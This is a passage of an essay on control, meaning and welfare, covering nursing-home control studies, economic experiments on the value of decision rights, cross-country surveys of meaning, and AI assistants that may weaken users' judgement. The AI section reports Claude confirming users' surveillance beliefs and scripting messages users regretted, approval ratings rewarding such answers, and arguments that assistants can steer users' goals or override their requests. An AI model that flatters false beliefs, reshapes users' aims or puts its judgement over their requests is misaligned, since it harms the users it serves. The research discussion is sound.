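Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. The usual calculations treat the study as having 91 participants, but the only random choice was which of two floors got which treatment. Hall suggests, for example, that fitter residents might have lived higher up because they could manage the stairs, or that one floor might have had more sunshine or kinder staff.

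These differences are more of a problem for the deaths than for the three-week results. If the fourth floor was sunnier after the talk, it was presumably sunnier before it too, so comparing how much residents changed would largely cancel this out. But it would not cancel out other changes that came with the treatment. For example, the fourth-floor staff may have begun to expect more of residents who had just heard that they were in charge, or to talk to them more. The nurses also supplied the most striking results, and although they didn't know the hypothesis, they could have heard what the administrator said.

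The experiment also had no comparison group that heard neither talk. The nurses thought that 71% of the second-floor residents had deteriorated in three weeks, so part of the gap may come from the harm of telling old people that the staff were responsible for their happiness, rather than from the benefit of extra control. That harm would still be worth knowing about, since a comfortable world might give everyone much the same message.

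Another difficulty is that the fourth-floor residents got an encouraging talk, some choices and a plant to look after, all at once. The plant may have mattered because it needed them rather than because they had chosen it, which in Wolf's terms would make it a small source of meaning rather than of control. Residents of both floors could also already visit friends and use the lounge, so the talk may have changed how much control people felt they had more than how much they really had.

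The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports criticisms by the psychologist James Coyne. He considers the experiment typical of a period when well-known researchers ran striking studies with small samples and weak controls, and admits he ran some himself.

Later tests don't settle the matter, largely because most were also small. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a test with 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio that did include a group that heard neither message. Residents in the responsibility group had a bird feeder at their window and were to tell the staff when the food ran low. They did better than the others, but having birds to watch may have helped. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who heard a message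 about personal control, and had real chances to exercise it, with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. *Leisure, Perceptions of Control and Well-Being* reports a study that gave 43 older people in institutions different amounts of choice over their leisure.

A study by Craig Knight and colleagues (2010) is more relevant to collective self-direction. When 27 residents moved into a new care facility, those on one floor decided together how to decorate the communal areas, while staff decided for those on the other floor. The residents who had decided together reported better well-being and used the shared rooms more. The study was again tiny and assigned residents by floor, and decorating shared rooms together is very different from governing a country.

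Rodin reviewed the wider evidence in *Science* in 1986 and concluded that restricting older people's control harms their health and that giving nursing-home residents more options improves it. But she found that people vary more in how much control they want as they get older, and that more control sometimes causes stress, worry and self-blame. Some control probably does most residents some good, though how much is uncertain, and there is no good evidence that it helps them live longer.

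This finding is of limited use in judging a comfortable world, because the residents benefited from deciding about plants, films and furniture while other people ran the home. The rulers of a much larger institution could offer choices this small without giving up anything important. So even if control improves narrow welfare, people might get most of the improvement from small decisions and still have no say in where their society is going.

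### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have also measured how much money people give up to keep control. In the experiments reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), each participant chose between two bets. One paid out only if she later answered a particular quiz question correctly, and the other only if her partner answered a different question correctly. The experimenters separately asked how likely she thought she and her partner each were to answer correctly.

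Suppose the prize is *M*, and a participant thinks that she has a probability *p* of answering correctly and her partner a probability *q*. Her bets are then worth *pM* and *qM* on average. If *q* is larger than *p* and she still bets on herself, she gives up

(q − p) × M.

For example, suppose the prize is $20, and she gives herself a 60% chance and her partner a 70% chance. She expects to make $12 by betting on herself and $14 by betting on her partner. If she bets on herself, she gives up $2, or about 14% of what she could have expected, so having her money depend on her own answer must be worth at least $2 to her.

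Given their stated beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They bet on themselves in 64.9%. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

The 56.4% already accounts for overconfidence, the obvious alternative explanation, because it is based on how well people believed they would do, not on how well they did. Many people overrate their quiz skills, but those who bet accordingly are still trying to make money. In their 2012 working paper, the same economists estimated that only 34% of the tendency to choose control over the better-paying bet had to come from a taste for control, with overconfidence explaining part of the rest. People may also be modest when an experimenter asks how well they will do, and more confident when they bet. It would then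 look as if they knowingly gave up more money than they did.

The participant chooses between the bets either way, so she is paying for the result to depend on what she does, not for the right to choose. This is close to what Nozick thought his result machine would take away. The experiment is perhaps the nearest thing to a test of that machine, although a quiz question is small compared with a life.

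Bartling, Fehr and Herz studied decision rights more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). One participant, the principal, holds the right to make a decision that affects her own earnings and those of another participant, the agent. Whoever decides picks a project and pays for effort, which raises the project's chance of success. The principal states what she would do if she kept the right, and the least effort from the agent for which she would hand it over. The agent decides if his chosen effort reaches this minimum. Otherwise, the principal decides. Her best strategy is therefore to set the minimum at the point where she doesn't mind which of them decides.

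Later, the experimenters offer her the same two prospects as plain lotteries, with the same chances and the same payments to both people, but with nothing for anyone to decide. They ask what certain sum she would accept in place of each. She had been indifferent between the two prospects before, so if she cared only about the payments, she should name equal sums. Suppose she instead wants 117 points for the lottery based on the agent deciding and 100 for the one based on her deciding. Then the right to decide was worth 17 points to her, because she had been willing to give it up only if the agent's prospect was that much better.

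The average premium was about 17%, and Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right beyond what it earned them. The design has an advantage over the quiz because it doesn't depend on people's beliefs about their own abilities, but it does require them to understand a rather complicated rule. A participant who set a high minimum to be safe, because they were unsure how it worked, would appear to value control.

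Economists disagree about what people are paying for. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, describes later experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate the wish for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance was a significant motive. This result gives little support to Pettit's view that what matters is not being subject to someone else's will, though an anonymous laboratory partner has little power over a participant. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites contrary evidence from a study by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which participants disliked having other people affect their earnings.

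*Don't patronize me!* suggests that people want to shape what happens. It also cites experiments in which people refused to rely on an algorithm that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust its predictions. As with the houseplants, a little control may be enough to satisfy people, even if it hardly changes the outcome.

### Paying for control and valuing it

Bartling and colleagues hope that their method will help economists give empirical content to ideas such as freedom of choice and individual autonomy. They call the value they measured "intrinsic", meaning that it goes beyond the payments at stake in the decision. Most philosophers mean something stronger by the word. A hedonist can accept every figure in the paper and say that people enjoy deciding things and pay for that enjoyment, as they pay to see a film. Control would then be valuable only as a means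 to pleasure, as the instrumental claim holds.

A desire theorist would take the payments more seriously, since they show that people want control itself and not only its benefits. But payments may understate the value of control to people whose preferences have adapted to having little of it. A resident who had spent ten years in a home where staff decided everything might offer nothing for the right to choose her own bedtime, yet few of us would conclude that the right was worthless to her.

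A large trial that randomly assigned many homes could show much more about narrow welfare, including whether residents who make more decisions live longer or feel happier, and for how long. Suppose it found no difference, and that most residents would pay nothing to choose. Someone who thinks agency is part of a good life, or valuable apart from welfare, could still say that staff should ask before moving a resident's furniture. If the trial instead found a large benefit, and a harmless pill later produced the same benefit without any decisions, she would think the residents on the pill had still lost something. She may be right in both cases, but she would need a different argument, because the trial would have measured only the residents' health, happiness and willingness to pay.

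## Life satisfaction and meaning in rich and poor countries

The nursing-home researchers asked residents how happy and active they felt, but not whether their lives had a purpose. Gallup has asked people that question in most of the world's countries. People in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, but less likely to say their lives have a purpose. This doesn't confirm that comfort takes purpose out of life, as Nietzsche and Huxley's Savage might conclude, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and a survey records only whether people feel that their lives have a purpose.

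### Oishi and Diener's comparison of 132 countries

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener drew this contrast in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, they used answers from more than 140,000 people in 132 countries to the 2007 Gallup World Poll. Respondents answered yes or no to "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" They also answered questions about their life satisfaction and whether religion was an important part of their daily lives.

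Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but a larger share of people in poor countries said their lives had a purpose. Oishi and Diener write, in a passage quoted by the news site Today, that the "overwhelming majority" of people in poor countries said this. Only about two-thirds did in Japan, France and Spain, though that is still a majority in some of the world's most comfortable countries.

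Countries with a higher average sense of meaning tend to have lower average life satisfaction, but the relationship is weak. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of the research, gives the correlation between the two averages as −0.33. The square of that is 0.11, so one measure accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other.

Oishi and Diener also found higher suicide rates in richer countries. In *Mind the level*, a critique of the study, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) report that suicide rates correlated with national wealth (0.28) but hardly at all with life satisfaction (0.02). These correlations do not establish that people kill themselves for lack of purpose rather than lack of satisfaction. Kuppens and Pollet point out that countries differ greatly in how fully they record suicides, even within the same region, and that poorer people and poorer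 neighbourhoods are at greater risk of suicide, the reverse of the pattern between countries.

Their main objection is that Oishi and Diener commit the ecological fallacy, which is to infer something about individuals from figures for whole groups. Suppose that in a poor country 90% of poorer citizens and 95% of richer ones say their lives have a purpose, and that in a rich country the figures are 65% and 75%. A smaller share of people in the rich country report a purpose, but within each country richer people are more likely to report one.

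Kuppens and Pollet found in Oishi and Diener's own data that people with higher incomes were slightly *more* likely to report a purpose, after allowing for age, sex, marital status, religiosity and national wealth. They sorted people into 29 income brackets, from nothing to $125,000 a year or more, and the coefficient was 0.004 per bracket. If the analysis counted yes as 1 and no as 0, that is a difference of about 11 percentage points between the bottom bracket and the top.

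So a person who becomes better off than her neighbours doesn't seem to lose her sense of purpose. Living in a rich society could still weaken everyone's sense of purpose, rich or poor. Oishi and Diener's result is evidence for this, but their 132 countries are weaker evidence than 132 independent cases would be, because neighbouring countries share much of their history and culture.

### The Global Flourishing Study

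*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a project that aims to survey the same people every year for five years. The first wave covered 202,898 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of 22 countries. To measure meaning, researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile they felt the things they did were and how much they agreed that they understood their purpose in life.

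Richer countries again tended to report less meaning but more financial security. VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relationship between meaning and gross domestic product (GDP) per person "particularly striking", but say they are not claiming that GDP lowers meaning. *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World*, which uses the same data, ranks Indonesia first and Mexico second, with the Philippines, Egypt, Argentina, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil also in the top nine. Japan came last. Tanzania, the poorest country in the study, is not among the leaders, so poverty alone does not put a country near the top.

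The other half of the contrast, that people in rich countries are more satisfied, turns out to depend on how one asks. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, compared three questions from the study:

| What people rated from 0 to 10 | Correlation with GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Where they stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best | 0.58 |
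| How satisfied they are with life as a whole | 0.05 |
| How happy they usually feel | −0.08 |

Egypt came 21st of 22 on the ladder but third on satisfaction. Lomas and colleagues cite evidence that the image of a ladder makes people think about power, achievement and success, which might explain why richer countries do well on it. With only 22 countries, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for satisfaction could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.38 to 0.46. The choice of countries also matters, because the Global Flourishing Study includes no low-income countries, and Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction rises with national income up to about $15,000 per person and then flattens. Still, among middle-income and rich countries, when people are asked directly how satisfied they are, there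 may be no gain in satisfaction to offset the loss of meaning.

### Religion as an explanation

Oishi and Diener attribute part of the difference in meaning to religion. In their account religion is a mediator, meaning that wealth goes with less religion, and less religion goes with less meaning. One can write the total difference that wealth makes as

c = c′ + a × b,

where *a* is the difference in religiosity that goes with wealth, *b* is the difference in meaning that goes with religiosity, and *c′* is whatever religion doesn't account for. To take invented numbers, suppose that a rich country has 40 percentage points fewer religious people than a poor one, and that each point goes with a drop of 0.3 points in the share who report a purpose. Religion then accounts for a gap of 12 points. If the whole gap is 15 points, only 3 are left for comfort, lack of struggle and everything else.

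The mediation remained significant when Oishi and Diener controlled for education, fertility and individualism. Kuppens and Pollet object that Oishi and Diener mixed the individual and country levels by estimating the mediation separately for each. When Kuppens and Pollet modelled both levels together, religious people reported more meaning than non-religious people, and people in religious countries reported more meaning than people in secular ones, even after controlling for their own religiosity.

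This weakens the argument that people need struggle. If the gap is mostly due to religion, a country could become rich and safe without losing much felt purpose, provided its people stayed religious or found something else that gave them purpose. Kass and the Savage would probably agree that religion matters, but they also claim that comfort itself is the problem.

They could reply that comfort makes people give up religion. *Could Wealth Make Religiosity Less Needed for Subjective Well-Being?* cites studies in which religiosity fell over time as economies and personal incomes grew. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes the theory that religion mainly helps people cope with misery, and Oishi and Diener likewise think it helps them make meaning out of extreme hardship. If so, comfort reduces felt meaning indirectly, by weakening religion. But this reply depends on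 comfort being the cause of the decline, and there are rival explanations. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, for instance, attributes it to automation. Mediation analysis of answers from a single year can't show which explanation is right, because it assumes a causal order rather than testing it.

### Children, friends, schooling and hardship

Oishi and Diener found that people in richer countries also had fewer children, more education and more individualistic attitudes, which were all associated with higher satisfaction and lower meaning. Family size is a plausible cause, since children give parents someone to be devoted to, as Wolf was when she stayed up sewing her daughter's costume. Education is a less plausible cause, because if schooling reduced people's sense of purpose, we would expect better-educated people to report less meaning. In the Global Flourishing Study,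 better-educated people in most countries reported somewhat higher well-being overall, and VanderWeele and colleagues say that meaning follows broadly similar patterns.

The evidence on social ties is mixed. PBS's *Residents of poor countries have greater sense of meaning in life* (2013) attributes the difference partly to strong family ties, and in the Global Flourishing Study people in richer countries often reported worse relationships. But *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, based on Gallup data from 2009 to 2019, scores social well-being at 0.95 in Norway, 0.93 in New Zealand and 0.87 in Indonesia.

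*Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) suggests instead that the happiness of people with money depends less on a sense of meaning, because they can buy enjoyable experiences and pay somebody else to do their chores. People without money have to rely more on sources of happiness that cost little, including the meaning they find in relationships and religion. If so, prosperity need not destroy meaning, but prosperous people may be less likely to notice losing it. That would make it harder to judge a comfortable world by asking its residents how happy they are.

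The Global Flourishing Study also tests more directly whether hardship gives people a sense of purpose, because it asked adults about their childhoods. In the United States and Argentina, people whose families had struggled financially reported more meaning as adults, and in Poland, people who had grown up comfortably reported less. But this pattern appeared only in some countries, and nearly everywhere people who had suffered abuse or felt like outsiders as children reported less meaning. Some kinds of hardship may help some people find a purpose, but these results give little support to a general defence of suffering. They also rely on memory, and people who have found a purpose may remember their early struggles differently.

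### What a yes might mean

A person who says that her life has an important purpose may mean that she is devoted to something, such as her children or her work, or that God has a purpose for her, whatever she is doing. A believer who has just lost her job and her friends could truthfully answer yes in the second sense, while an atheist who spends her days nursing the sick might answer no because she thinks the universe has no purposes. If many people understand the question in the second way, then religious belief is part of what they report when they answer yes, more than a cause of the feeling that Oishi and Diener wanted to measure.

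The Global Flourishing Study's wording partly avoids this problem, because people can find what they do worthwhile without having any view about the universe. But Lomas and colleagues report that answers to this question correlate more strongly with life satisfaction (0.61) than with whether people say they understand their purpose (0.50). The question may therefore measure contentment as much as meaning.

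Changing the questions can also change the ranking. Indonesia came first for meaning in the Global Flourishing Study, but Iceland, Canada, New Zealand and Norway score slightly higher on the purpose index in *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that translation and differences in how people use rating scales may affect comparisons between countries, and they advise against treating the order of countries as a ranking. They do not think differences in scale use fully explain Japan's low scores, since Japan also scores low when they group the answers into two categories.

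People's expectations probably matter too. Indonesians were the most likely of the 22 populations to feel they had a political voice, while this was one of Sweden's weakest results. Few political scientists would conclude that Swedes have less say in their government than Indonesians do. Swedes may expect more of a say, and expectations could affect answers about purpose in the same way.

Even a perfect measure of felt meaning would leave out half of what Wolf means by the word. Surveys can measure whether people in one country are more strongly attached to something than people in another, but not whether the thing is worth their attachment. Taylor's Sisyphus, drugged into loving his stone, would presumably tell Gallup that his life had an important purpose. The man in Nozick's example who never learns that his family despises him might say the same.

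### Countries that grow richer

None of these comparisons follows a country as it becomes richer. Life satisfaction is higher in rich countries than in poor ones at any given time, but, as Proto and Rustichini recount, the economist Richard Easterlin found no significant relationship between income and happiness over time. The same might be true of meaning. People in poor countries might report more of it because of long-standing differences in religion and family life, and might continue to do so after their countries became rich.

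Oishi and Diener hoped to track countries over time to see whether prosperity reduces religion and meaning. The studies showing that religiosity falls with growth are some evidence for the first step, but we lack good evidence that felt meaning then falls too. The Global Flourishing Study will not provide it soon. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of participants returned for the second wave, on average about fourteen months after the first. Only 38% returned in Indonesia, compared with 84% in the United States. Padgett and colleagues note that people's sense of meaning is fairly stable over one or two years, so real changes might not show up yet, and five years is a short time in the growth of an economy.

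Differences between age groups offer a rough substitute. Averaged across the 22 countries, older people report more meaning than younger ones, as we might expect if each generation grew up more comfortably than the last and found less meaning as a result. But people may also find more meaning as they age, and VanderWeele and colleagues say that only later waves of the study can distinguish between the two explanations.

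In these data, a country can have a good deal of narrow welfare with relatively little felt meaning, or the reverse. Sweden came second on the ladder but scored relatively low for purpose, while Kenya came 20th for life satisfaction and eighth for meaning. However, Indonesia came first for both satisfaction and meaning, and Japan scored low for both. Among individuals, satisfaction and meaning usually go together. Nobody has shown that making people more comfortable lowers their felt meaning.

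The surveys are even weaker evidence about a world in which people have comfort but no control. Most adults in Sweden and Japan still earn a living, bring up children or vote, and they have more options than most people in Kenya. If they feel less purpose, the cause is probably not a lack of control over their lives.

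## AI assistants that users like and that may weaken their judgement

People already choose to give AI assistants some control over their decisions. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Many want help with code or homework, but some ask whether to leave their partner and then send the message the assistant writes for them. This help may make people worse at judging things for themselves, without them or the companies behind the assistants noticing.

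### A loss that leaves the user satisfied

Suppose Leila has just started managing a small team, and two of its members have quarrelled. The suspected mechanism works like this:

1. Leila asks an assistant what to do and follows its advice.
2. She therefore gets less practice at settling quarrels.
3. With less practice, she becomes less able to tell good advice from bad.
4. Her own judgement now looks worse beside the assistant's, so she asks sooner and about more things.
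5. She is satisfied throughout, because each answer saves her trouble and seems sensible.

Suppose Leila would handle 70% of her quarrels well on her own, and the assistant gives good advice 90% of the time. If she always follows its advice, 90% of her quarrels end well. Her own ability could then fall to 50% without changing how any of them end.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment on logic puzzles. People who used AI in the middle phase later did worse on their own than their assisted scores suggested, while people who asked for no help did better than their earlier scores suggested. An assisted score includes the assistant's work, so someone who sees only assisted scores can't tell whether the person is learning or forgetting.

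Approval ratings have the same fault. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions to reward the assistant. Developers now also use other methods, but human feedback remains central. Leila rates an answer when she gets it, but any loss of judgement would appear months later, when she had to manage without help. By then her ratings would also be less informative, because if she could no longer check advice, she could only rate how convincing it sounded.

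### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a related harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't match those values. This is different from losing influence over institutions or losing a skill. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device is not disempowered by this definition.

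Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her realising, to put economic needs above the environment. Or she might be short of time and let it draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for these three harms, which they call reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody really values. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each harm. A user who asks the assistant whether she is a good person would count as moderate for value judgements, and one who trusts no ethical guidance except the assistant's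 would count as severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%), which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues note that an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion among them.

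In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that the security services were following them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending what it wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%, but found no confirmed distortion of value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the assistant.

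The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often included regret. Users therefore seem to have given lower ratings only for harm they noticed.

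This evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the assistant, its users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. They examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone's judgement weakened over time.

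They also tested a preference model, of the kind used to train assistants, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. When the model picked the best of up to 32 possible answers, the share of disempowering ones barely changed. So the model did little to discourage such answers, though it also didn't encourage them as raw approval might.

### Working alone after help

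Controlled experiments can test the second and third steps of the mechanism more directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all fifteen alone. On the last three, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

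That comparison has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the assistant group, so the control group lost many more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a short unaided test first. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%, and more skipping among people who had used AI.

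The participants wouldn't have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. They had probably had less practice, and some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, especially as they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a task take seconds, doing it themselves feels like more effort. People who always use an assistant also don't find out what they can do without it. If this is right, delegating one task makes people more inclined to delegate the next, as the fourth step requires. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so we don't know whether the effect lasts even a day.

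How people use the assistant may matter more than whether they have one. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. However, people who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The assistant can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably keener to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less keen.

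Contractor and Reyes (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the labs, chosen at random, allowed AI. Students from those labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders preferred the essays these students wrote without help.

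Contractor and Reyes also found that the benefit faded for students who had AI write for them, but this finding is weak because those students were only 9% of the AI users, which must be fewer than ten people. A more important difference from Liu's experiments may be that the students in Contractor and Reyes's study were trying to learn. They knew that they would be tested afterwards and that their pay depended on how well they did, whereas Liu's participants only had to get through a list of problems.

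Other studies have found mixed effects on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. In another experiment, with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. That study was not randomised, so other differences may explain part of the pattern.

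These tests all concern sums, reading or facts, but a study in medicine comes closer to professional judgement. After a group of hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly decline. The experiments make it plausible that handing over a task can leave people with less practice and patience, but none of them followed anyone from the first piece of advice to a lasting inability to check it.

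### Russell and Rousse on enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the long-run version of this worry "enfeeblement" in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026), Russell fears that machines will take over so much work that people gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain their own civilisation. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell thinks the remedy must be partly cultural, and wants people to prize autonomy, agency and ability.

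An obvious reason to worry about the passengers is that the ship might break down. If the machines never failed, Russell's critics could ask what the passengers were missing. Rousse has an answer, because he thinks that what is most at risk is the capacity to care, meaning to be involved in a world where some things matter more than others. He divides it into four skills:

- *Receptivity* is being open to things that strike us as important before we have calculated their use, as when someone falls in love. A menu of options chosen to suit us leaves less room for this.
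- *Linguistic articulation* is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can share. Rousse's examples include the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against it.
- *Commitment under uncertainty* is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee. Someone who always waits for the best recommendation may get out of the habit.
- *Conscientious coordination* is making requests and promises, repairing misunderstandings and holding one another to account. People might do less of this if their assistants arranged everything between themselves.

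Rousse thinks these skills fade unless people practise them, because there is always more to do for anything we care about. This makes enfeeblement a loss of meaning as well as competence. In Wolf's terms, a person without these skills would lack the subjective half of a meaningful life, even if worthwhile projects were available to her. But caring is not enough to make a life good, and Rousse admits that drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own.

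Rousse's account is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure whether people care less than they used to. The users who regretted their scripted messages seem to illustrate a failure of articulation, since they sent words that weren't theirs, but their regret means they evidently still cared. An assistant might also help a shy person say something she could never have said alone. Rousse allows for this, as he wants assistants to help people put their own concerns into provisional words, but not to do all of it for them.

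### Serving intentions and changing them

An assistant might also change what people care about while doing exactly what they ask. Researchers often call an AI system safe if it does what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this standard is too weak because it treats human intentions as fixed. Many things influence people's intentions, and a powerful assistant would be one of them.

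One can put the argument in symbols. Let F(a, g) measure how well an action *a* serves a person's goals *g*. If her goals are fixed, a system can raise F only by finding better actions. But if its actions also affect her goals, it is really maximising

F(a, g(a)),

and it can score well by leading her towards goals that are easier to serve. Suppose a man wants to become a good cook. An assistant could teach him, which is slow and often frustrating. Or it could suggest slightly easier meals each week until he wanted only to have dinner delivered, and then serve that wish perfectly. At no point would it have disobeyed him, and it would not have needed any aim of gaining power over him.

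He might not notice the loss either. Mitelut and colleagues review evidence that people's sense of control can be mistaken and that others can manipulate it. They argue that nothing in human evolution protects us from this kind of loss. In their simulations, an AI that could affect simulated people's values changed their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. They propose capping such influence and treating the preservation of agency as a separate goal from giving people what they want.

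An opponent could reply that a system that served people's intentions would preserve their agency, because people already intend to keep it. Mitelut and colleagues answer that agency is too important to leave implicit. They could add that people whose intentions had changed might no longer intend to keep it. However, simple simulations cannot establish their claim that such systems *converge* on depleting agency. Training a system on ratings of single answers also gives it little incentive to shape what people want later, though it might still change their goals by accident.

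There is still little direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. Their own search found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but it could only detect distortion that users revealed in what they said. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 AI models support users' agency, for example by encouraging them to learn. It scored replies to simulated users, so it did not measure any change in people. To test the central claim, researchers would have to follow real users for months or years and see whether their aims had drifted towards what the assistant does well.

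### Protecting users from their own requests

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge which interactions preserve human agency. This is awkward because people would then rely on a machine's judgement of when they were losing their agency in order to keep it.

The difficulty arises even in small requests. Suppose Leila asks for a message to send to her quarrelling colleagues, and the assistant asks her what she would like to say. This helps her if she wants to get better at writing such messages, but it gets in her way if she has a sick child at home and only ten minutes to spare. Either way, the assistant has put its own view of what is good for her above what she asked for.

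Rousse cites the writer Brian Christian, one of Liu's co-authors, who observes that good carers often act against someone's immediate preferences to help them flourish. This is true of parents and some teachers, but Leila is an adult who hasn't asked for that kind of care. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own may disempower the user, even when it is trying to help.

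The results of *HumanAgencyBench* suggest that respecting users and protecting them can pull apart. In one test, simulated users asked the assistant to make an important life decision for them, and it scored well by leaving the decision to them. In another, they had an odd priority, such as caring about palindromes more than money, and it scored well by going along with this. Anthropic's models did best on the first test and worst on the second:

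| Average score | Leaving important decisions to the user | Accepting the user's unusual values |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | 25.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% | 52.0% |
| All 25 models | 39.2% | 42.1% |

xAI's models showed the reverse pattern. An assistant that is readier to say no may do so both when a user gives up a decision that should be hers and when she has simply made an unusual one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Human raters also agreed only weakly with one another about how well a reply supported agency, so a developer who wanted to protect it would first have to decide whose idea of it to use.

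Laukkonen and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". If Leila tells the assistant to make her try first, the assistant serves her considered wish by doing so, even when this frustrates her. She is like Pettit's Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard. Laukkonen and colleagues add that people who want an assistant that just follows instructions should be free to have one.

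This seems the right answer for people who make the choice while they can still judge it well. It doesn't help people who just use the company's default setting, and those who depend most on an assistant may also be the least likely to ask it to hold back. Leila may also change her mind. If the assistant gives way at once, it protects her very little, but if it refuses, it overrides her after all. A delay like Andrea's twenty-four hours might be a reasonable compromise. An assistant could also tell Leila now and then how well she does without it, to help her decide for herself. In an acute crisis, as Sharma and colleagues say, her safety should come first.

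### Delegating to make room for other choices

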